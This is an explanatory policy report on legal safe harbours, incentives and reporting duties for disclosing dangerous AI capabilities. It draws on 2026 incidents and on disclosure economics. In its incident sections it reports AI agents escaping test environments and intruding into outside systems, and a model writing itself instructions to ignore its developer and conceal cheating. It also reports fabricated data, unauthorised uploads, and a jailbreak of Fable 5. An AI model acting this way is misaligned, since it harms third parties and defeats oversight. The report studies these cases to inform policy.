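# Safe harbours and rewards for publishing dangerous-capability findings in AI

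## Dangerous-capability findings and what it costs to publish them

Companies that build advanced AI models test whether the models could help someone cause severe harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, and whether they could escape the developer's control. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can materially help cause such harm. The developer is often the first to learn of it, and sometimes the only one. Publishing it can bring lawsuits, trouble with regulators and lost business. A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from a stated legal consequence if they meet stated conditions. Safe harbours and rewards of money or reputation are one way to get developers to publish findings they would otherwise keep to themselves. Most of the developers concerned are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose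 models. Legislators define them by computing power and sometimes by revenue.

### How a test becomes a finding

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, described a biology test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. The company asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Each had 16 hours over three days.

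Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer, so Anthropic gave participants a version without its harmlessness safeguards and equipped it with search and research tools. Anthropic also ran the model five times as an autonomous agent, in case the human participants were limiting its performance.

Graders marked each protocol against a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each an error that would ruin the procedure. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the autonomous runs averaged 4.0. Ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The still older Opus 4.5 had a better average, 5.6, but participants in that trial had four days instead of three.

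Although Mythos Preview missed the threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and the company applied strong blocking filters and access controls. Other results in the same card help to explain this caution. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, against a bar of 0.80, and the median outside expert gave it a grade that Anthropic counts as a meaningful signal of the ability to give such help. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold for new kinds of weapon.

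The 4.3 result was accurate, but it would have misled a reader who saw it alone. Leaving out the other results would have been a material omission, meaning the absence of a fact that would change a reasonable reader's assessment of the risk. Readers also can't compare the 4.3 with results for later models, because Anthropic's lists of biological tests for Mythos 5 in June and the later Mythos 5.1 no longer included the protocol trial.

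How a tester elicits a model's capabilities can alone determine what a test finds. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute plotted steps completed against tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, as a rough measure of effort. In The Decoder's version of the chart, the curves for the newest models climb steeply past one million tokens. A tester who stopped at one million could truthfully report that the model was much less capable.

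UK AISI acted here as an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims. Others call such bodies third-party auditors or, in some bills, independent verification organizations.

### What a developer can disclose, and what it may hold back

Disclosure means passing a finding to anyone outside the developer. Publication is disclosure to the public, while a confidential report goes to a regulator or another limited recipient. Disclosure quality is how true, complete, specific and timely a disclosure is. A report on the virology trial is true if the average was 4.3, and complete if it includes the results that point the other way. It is specific if it gives the number of participants, the hours, the tools and the state of the safeguards, and timely if it arrives while somebody can still act on it.

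Developers hold three kinds of information that they might prefer to keep quiet. A capability result, such as the virology score, shows what a model can do, normally with its safeguards off. A safeguard weakness is a way around the protections on a model in use, such as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. An incident is something that has already happened, such as a criminal using the model in an intrusion.

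Regulators in many fields reduce penalties for self-reporting, which means disclosing one's own violation or hazard before the authorities find it. But an AI model's high score on a biology test breaks no law, so there is usually no penalty to reduce. Immunity from lawsuits is more useful in that case. It often takes the form of an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the claimant's facts are true, provided the defendant proves that the defence's conditions are met.

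| Protection or reward | What it is chiefly meant to bring out |
|---|---|
| Lower penalties for self-reporting | Incidents, and safeguard weaknesses that put the developer in breach of a rule |
| Confidentiality, with limits on using a report against the reporter | Safeguard weaknesses, incidents, and the sensitive detail behind capability results |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Capability results and descriptions of safeguards in published safety reports |
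| Money, reputation or regulatory credit | Capability results, and safeguard weaknesses where a developer pays people to find them |

### The costs of publishing

A plaintiff who sues over a harm often has to show that the defendant knew, or should have known, about the danger. A published finding is strong evidence of this. If someone used a model in an attack, the victim's lawyers could quote the developer's own system card. This is still mostly a fear, and no clear example of such a suit over a dangerous-capability finding is known. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a June 2026 lawsuit over Anthropic's models, but the defendant was the US government.

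Damage to reputation is easier to find. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had contributed to public anxieties by first claiming that Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and it urged regulators to cut through the hype. A developer that announces an alarming result can therefore be accused both of building something dangerous and of exaggerating, sometimes by the same critic.

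Competitors can also learn from disclosures. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) looked at models that developers use for their own research. They warn that details of computing budgets or model families could reveal a company's strategy, including a new training run well before release, and that news of a shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up. They present these as risks to manage and document no case of a rival profiting. They also note that developers already routinely publish scores on some of the relevant benchmarks. If so, the commercial cost comes more from publishing the details an outsider needs to judge a score than from publishing the score itself.

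The remaining harm falls on the public as well as the developer, because a published finding can help attackers. A capability result indicates which model is worth misusing or stealing, and for what. A safeguard weakness is more directly useful, since anyone who reads the method can try it until the developer fixes it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is discoverability, and a technique that is already widely known and available online scores high, so publishing an unfixed jailbreak raises its severity rating.

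The specific details that make a report worth reading are also useful to attackers. Some weaknesses can be disclosed without explaining how to exploit them. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model. This disclosure helps readers judge the risk without giving a thief a method, though it does confirm that there is something to steal. When the method is the whole finding, the obvious solution is to publish a summary and put the details in a confidential report.

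### Intervention: the export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), it was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with White House officials and, at their encouragement, with the Treasury Secretary. At least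 five other companies also called officials, according to a source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also agreed to inform the government "of any malicious activity", in Lutnick's words (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

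The public record does not show that Anthropic's own published findings played any part in the order. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, News Times (2026) reported. He cited a rule about foreign military intelligence but did not explain which such uses the models enabled, Harvard Law Review notes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to the reported jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. In S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he did not mention anything Anthropic had published.

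There is a weaker, indirect case that Anthropic's publicity about Mythos contributed to the order. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had spent two months publicising Mythos's capabilities, and Gizmodo argued that this made such an order foreseeable. But the government had other ways of learning about the models. It had tested Fable 5's safeguards with Anthropic before the launch. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, after a dispute over which foreign organisations had received Mythos.

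An official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had written at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. If the official had that passage in mind, which is unknown, the government treated candour about a safeguard's limits as proof of recklessness, much as a plaintiff's lawyer would.

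The episode is therefore good evidence of the consequences a safeguard weakness can have once another company reports it to the government, but not of what happens when someone publishes a capability result. It also shows that the size of the response is hard to predict. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, although officials had maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. A safe harbour covers only the consequences written into it, so immunity under a state law would not have protected against a federal export order.

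### The opposite pull, and the design problem

Publishing a dangerous-capability finding can also benefit the developer. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners, foreign governments and businesses were "clamoring for access", Herrera and Nolan write, because a model that finds hidden flaws in software is valuable to anyone with software to defend. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presented impressive scientific results alongside its safety findings. A developer that publishes a frightening test score is also claiming to have built the strongest product, which gives it some reason to exaggerate.

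The commercial incentive to publish is far stronger for capability results than for safeguard weaknesses or incidents of criminal misuse, which don't attract customers. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to stay silent about weaknesses and incidents, and they can publish long, candid-looking capability results while saying little about either.

A legislator who wants all of this disclosed has to decide what a report must contain to earn protection, because protecting every report would encourage bad ones. A developer could repeat the virology trial with the safeguards on and a two-hour limit, publish the model's failure, and receive immunity. Even if every word were true, the public would be worse off than if the developer had published nothing, because the report would reassure them falsely.

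Suppose instead that only a flawless report qualifies for protection. No developer could count on writing one. Anthropic's trial had twelve participants in its main group and a threshold that the company set for itself, and its conclusion rested on what the company called judgment calls. A hostile expert could find fault with any of that years later. If publishing exposes a developer to $50 million in expected costs, and it sees a 5% chance that a court will call its report flawless, even complete immunity is worth only $2.5 million when it decides whether to publish. The remaining $47.5 million is still a reason not to, so the rule would produce no reports. A workable condition has to lie between the two, and the regulator who applies it will often be unable to tell a full report from a partial one.

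## What the law requires, and what developers disclosed in 2026

Legislators have so far relied mainly on duties to disclose, backed by fines. California's law took effect at the start of 2026, New York's and Illinois's follow in January 2027, and the European Union has had rules for makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The three state laws require the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. But the states' thresholds for reporting an incident are so high that no incident in 2026 clearly met them. The public learned about those incidents mostly from what the companies chose to say and what journalists found out.

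### Three state laws from one template

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

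The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

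SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them and decides whether to release a model. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card containing all this is enough. The legislature did not say how detailed the summaries must be. Anthropic gave the number of participants, the hours and the tools in its virology trial, although SB 53 did not specifically require these details.

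Developers give other information only to officials. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The legislature exempted both kinds of report from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

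New York's version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the wording comes from California's law. The main change is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules and may consider requiring further reports or publications. New York could therefore require more detail than California without passing another law.

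Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the sections on transparency reports and incident reports have no start date of their own, so they take effect with the Act on 1 January 2027. Only the framework and audit requirements start later, on 1 January 2028. Law firms describe these dates differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2028 for the framework and audits, but it lists only a disclosure statement to the state and the whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. A developer relying on that summary could miss the transparency and incident reporting duties.

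In 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require. This probably matters little, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

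Companies that sign the Code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can skip this for a model that is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. The public is therefore entitled to less information than in California. But if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it, a signatory must provide a detailed description of the model's evaluations, including the results and the strategies behind them.

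The EU Code also requires fuller incident reports than California does. In California, a developer must give a date, explain why the event qualifies, provide a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether it involved internal use. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to. A signatory of the EU Code must describe the chain of events and the harm in its first report, update that report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

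| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; transparency report at release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report and summary | Summaries of framework and model reports, where necessary |
| Officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California, plus the full audit report on request, subject to redactions | Incident reports; detailed evaluation records on request |
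| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
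| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Suppose again that publishing a finding exposes a developer to $50 million in expected costs. A single $1 million fine for keeping quiet would not make publishing cheaper, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. Several violations could add up to more, and a company might also care about the embarrassment of a lawsuit. All three states reserve these penalties for large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents. Illinois added a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement, which mainly covers ownership and contact details.

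The maximum European fine, under Article 101 of the AI Act, is much larger. It would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover. The Commission has also tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, says the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

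### Why the definitions missed the 2026 cases

All three states count the same events as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
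- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

In the best-known case of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models accessed a limited amount of private data, and no injuries have been reported. The state laws don't require developers to report a loss of control that injures no one, however serious the security failure. The harm was also far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

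Only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. A developer could answer that its agents were trying to finish a task, not to deceive anyone. The clause fits another OpenAI case better, in which an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore the developer's messages and conceal its cheating. Even then, the developer is the first to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. New York and Illinois shortened the deadline but kept the definition, so their laws would have made little difference to these cases had they been in force.

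The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A break-in that exposes some private data doesn't obviously fit this definition. However, the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and Commission guidance also treats such breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

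A capability result is even further from being reportable as an incident. If a developer finds that its model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, none of the three state laws treats the finding as an incident, because nothing has happened yet. The result should appear in a transparency report if the developer releases the model. If the developer keeps the model in-house, officials receive the result only if it is part of an assessment of risk from internal use, and the developer doesn't have to tell the public. Safeguard weaknesses discovered after release, like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, have no obvious place in either document unless the developer later releases a substantially modified model.

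### A federal duty to report dangerous capabilities

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, which would close part of this gap. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) takes these details from Moran's press release.

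The important change in Moran's bill is that a developer would have to report a capability before anyone was harmed. It is hard to say when a developer has discovered a capability, since test results can conflict, as Anthropic's did for Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department would choose the models covered and set the reporting thresholds, in consultation with developers and other experts. A clear threshold would settle some disputes, but it would also give developers a reason to stop testing just below it or to put little effort into elicitation, since they would not have to report capabilities they had not discovered. Reports would go to the government, and any publication would be a separate decision.

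### What came out during 2026

Because California's definition was so narrow and the other state laws were not yet in force, 2026 roughly shows what American developers disclose when no law clearly requires it. However, OpenAI also had European duties to consider.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public found out when Reuters reported it in early September. In a later Reuters story carried by The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company then promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

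In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

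OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. It said the models had gained access to the internet, exploited vulnerabilities and reached the private data. It called this the most severe model-driven activity of its kind to date. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside organisation investigate. This was its fullest disclosure about any of the incidents described here, and it concerned a break-in at another company, which had good reason to want an explanation.

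Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 past test runs and published a report on the breakouts it found among its own models. Unlike reports of single incidents, a review like this gives readers an idea of how common incidents are, because they can compare the number of incidents with the number of runs. However, The Indian Express wrote in September that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all reported incidents months after they happened.

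Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI likewise acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.

It is hard to tell from these episodes whether a safe harbour would have brought the information out sooner. OpenAI attributed its silence or delay to an unfinished investigation in the Medicare case and, in the wiki case, to its judgment that the behaviour wasn't serious or new enough. Neither reason concerns lawsuits, although a company worried about lawsuits might not say so. Fischer and Presta argue that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, partly because the main US hacking statute requires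 proof of intentional access. If they are right, legal immunity would have removed a fairly small legal risk. Their argument is strongest for criminal liability, though, and a victim could still try to sue for negligence. If OpenAI's explanation of the wiki case is accurate, a clearer rule about what counts as reportable would have helped more than protection from the consequences of reporting it.

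### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, less than two weeks after the wiki story, OpenAI announced a procedure for publishing cases of misalignment, its term for models behaving in ways their developers or users did not intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to publish it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. Cases that are "ready for disclosure" should be public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, go on a slower track with no such target.

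The company said it would lean towards publishing when unsure how much an incident mattered. It may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If colleagues overrule an employee who thinks a case should be public, the employee can take it to senior leadership.

Six and 12 business days are ambitious targets, and on paper the faster one beats California's 15 days for much less serious events. But the targets depend on how OpenAI's staff classify a case, and nobody outside the company takes part in that decision. The cases that outsiders most need to hear about quickly have no fixed target. OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach on the slow track, and the Medicare breach, which also involved a third party, would presumably have gone there too. Even if the framework had existed in June, Canberra would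 not necessarily have heard about it any sooner.

OpenAI published six cases along with the framework:

- An unreleased model in its Astra family put jailbreak-like instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models set out to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, then fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures.
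- Models twice uploaded files to public hosting services, without asking the user, to obtain citations or image-search results.
- Models in separate training samples used an internal software repository as a message board.
- A group of agents uploaded a workbook to the public internet to share it, despite instructions to use only local files.

The delays varied widely. One of the uploads happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. The workbook case dated from April, about five months before disclosure, and the self-written jailbreaks were discovered only the month before. These delays mostly predate the new targets, so they show OpenAI's earlier practice rather than how well the framework works.

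According to The Business Times, OpenAI described the six reports as an initial set, not a comprehensive account of all known or ongoing cases. The company also said that they did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers, and that readers should not use them to estimate how often misalignment occurs. This is a useful admission, but readers still cannot tell from the reports how many other cases OpenAI left out.

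### Who told the public first

| Case | When it happened | When it came out | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's six September cases | From October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | By July 2026 | July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's review of test runs | Months before publication | 2026 | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September 2026 | Reuters |
| RubyGems | By September 2026 | By mid-September 2026 | Third parties |
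| Gemini and three companies | 2026 | Nearly two months later | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI, in an email to the government |

The table has 12 cases, counting Anthropic's review as one and OpenAI's September reports as six. The developer disclosed the finding first in eight cases. Outsiders revealed three, if Google's case counts as one of them, since Google spoke only when a reporter called. The Medicare breach fits neither group well because OpenAI told a government before it told the public.

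The figure of eight out of 12 depends heavily on how developers divide up their reports. If OpenAI had published its September cases as one document, the figure would have been three out of seven. OpenAI has kept publishing, and by 16 October it had released 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Each new batch of minor cases raises the developers' share without showing that they are any more willing to publish serious ones.

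Leaving aside Anthropic's review, which covers several incidents, agents got into somebody else's site or systems in five cases: Hugging Face, the German wiki, RubyGems, the Medicare portal and the companies that Gemini hacked. The developer was clearly the first to tell the public in only one of them. But outsiders can only break the news of incidents that leave traces outside the company, so their discoveries would be mostly intrusions even if developers were equally slow to publish everything. The count therefore doesn't show that developers publish trivial cases and hide serious ones.

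The bigger problem is that the count omits cases nobody has disclosed. If there are eight of those, developers came forward first in eight cases out of 20, or 40%; if there are 388, they did so in eight out of 400, or 2%. The 12 known cases are consistent with either figure, so they can't show what fraction of incidents developers disclose, or whether that fraction is rising. They do show that at least once in 2026 a leading developer knew about an incident and decided not to publish it, and that others held back news for a month or more.

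It also reveals almost nothing about capability results. All 12 cases involve models misbehaving, and several left evidence on other people's computers. A worrying score on a biology test leaves no such evidence for a reporter to find, so people outside the company may never learn that the test took place unless an employee speaks up or a regulator asks for the records.

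## Why developers can stay silent without being assumed to hide the worst

If people knew that a developer had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and then published nothing, many would suspect that the result was alarming. Economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this kind of suspicion leads firms to disclose almost every result, even when no law requires it. Most of those conditions don't hold for AI testing. Most importantly, outsiders often don't know whether the developer has a result at all.

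### The unravelling argument

Economists call the process unravelling. Grossman explained it with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may say as little as he likes. With seven apples in the box, he could truthfully say "at least six", but he would earn more by saying "at least seven". Buyers who understand this take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and they take a missing label to mean an empty box. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

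The same reasoning applies to an AI test. Suppose the test gives each model a safety score from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), every score is equally likely, and a developer gains more the safer readers believe its model to be. Every developer has a score, but at first only those above 0.8 publish. The silent developers then average 0.4, so readers assume a score of 0.4 for any developer that stays silent. Every developer above 0.4 now gains by publishing and does so. The average of those still silent drops to 0.2, so everyone above 0.2 publishes, and the average drops again to 0.1. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

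Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman leaves out nothing that matters. If this worked for AI, a law against false statements would make safe harbours and duties to disclose unnecessary.

### Which assumptions fail for AI tests

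Grossman's buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom went further and assumed that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledged was an extreme form of the idea. Readers of AI safety reports can't verify this. Because of California's law, they know a large developer has made some assessment of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a model. They don't know every test it ran, how much effort it put into elicitation, or what it has learned about models it keeps in-house. When Anthropic's lists for later models left out the protocol trial, for example, readers couldn't tell whether the company had stopped running it.

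Publishing must also be free. For developers it carries the risk of lawsuits and government action, and it can help competitors and attackers.

Reports must also be verifiable. Grossman's examples are the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box, which any third party can easily check. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor. A developer's report falls in between, because it contains exact numbers but repeating the protocol trial would take a dozen biologists, three days and a version of the model without its safeguards.

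The argument also assumes that everyone agrees which news is bad. This assumption fails for capability results, which can attract customers as well as alarm regulators. If a developer publishes no score, readers can't be sure whether it is hiding a dangerous model or a mediocre one.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. The buyer can infer this only because he knows how many observations exist. Suppose test scores vary at random between 0 and 1. A developer that runs three tests and publishes all of them can expect to report an average of 0.5. One that runs 20 tests and publishes the best three can expect to report an average of about 0.9, although its model is no safer. A reader who doesn't know how many tests each developer ran can't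 tell the two apart.

### Dye's model: outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Milgrom suggested, but did not explore, a model in which the amount of data the salesman has varies and the buyer can't check it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the best-known version of his answer, investors don't know whether the manager has any information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Because investors can't distinguish a manager who knows nothing from one who has bad news, managers disclose only some of their news.

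In the AI version, each developer has a test result with probability p, and a developer without one can't prove it has none. Let x be the safety score that readers assume when a developer is silent. A developer gains by publishing a score above x or withholding one below x, so x is also the threshold for publication.

Some silent developers have no result. They make up a fraction 1 − p of all developers, and their models average 1/2, like models in general. Others have a result below x. They make up a fraction px, and their models average x/2. Readers who reason correctly assume the average for the whole silent group:

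x = [(1 − p)(1/2) + px(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + px]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is:

x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, the square root of 0.25 is 0.5, and x = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result, 25 have a result below one third and hide it, and 50 publish. Half of the silent developers have untested models, which average one half, and the other half are hiding bad results, which average one sixth. The average for the whole silent group is one third, which is what readers assumed.

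If p is 0.96, x falls to one sixth. The table shows how the outcome changes as testing becomes more common.

| Chance that a developer has a result | Developers withhold scores below | Publish, out of 100 | Hide a result | Have no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 96% | 0.17 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

More testing can increase the number of hidden results before reducing it. As the share of developers with a result rises from 36% to 75%, the number hiding one rises from 16 to 25, because more of them have something to hide. Above 75%, the number falls as silence becomes more suspicious. If a government encouraged testing and did nothing else, developers could therefore hide more findings than before, though they would also publish more.

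The developer with the most dangerous model gains most from the uncertainty. When p is 0.75, readers rate its model at one third when its true value is 0. Some of the loss falls on developers that never ran the test, because readers rate their models at one third instead of one half. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes silent firms with bad news as riding "on the coattails" of firms that know nothing.

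Published results also make the whole field look better than it is. At p = 0.75 they average two thirds, although the average AI model scores one half. Stanford's Kevin Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the threshold for publishing is always below the average, whatever the distribution of results, so developers in the model hide only below-average results.

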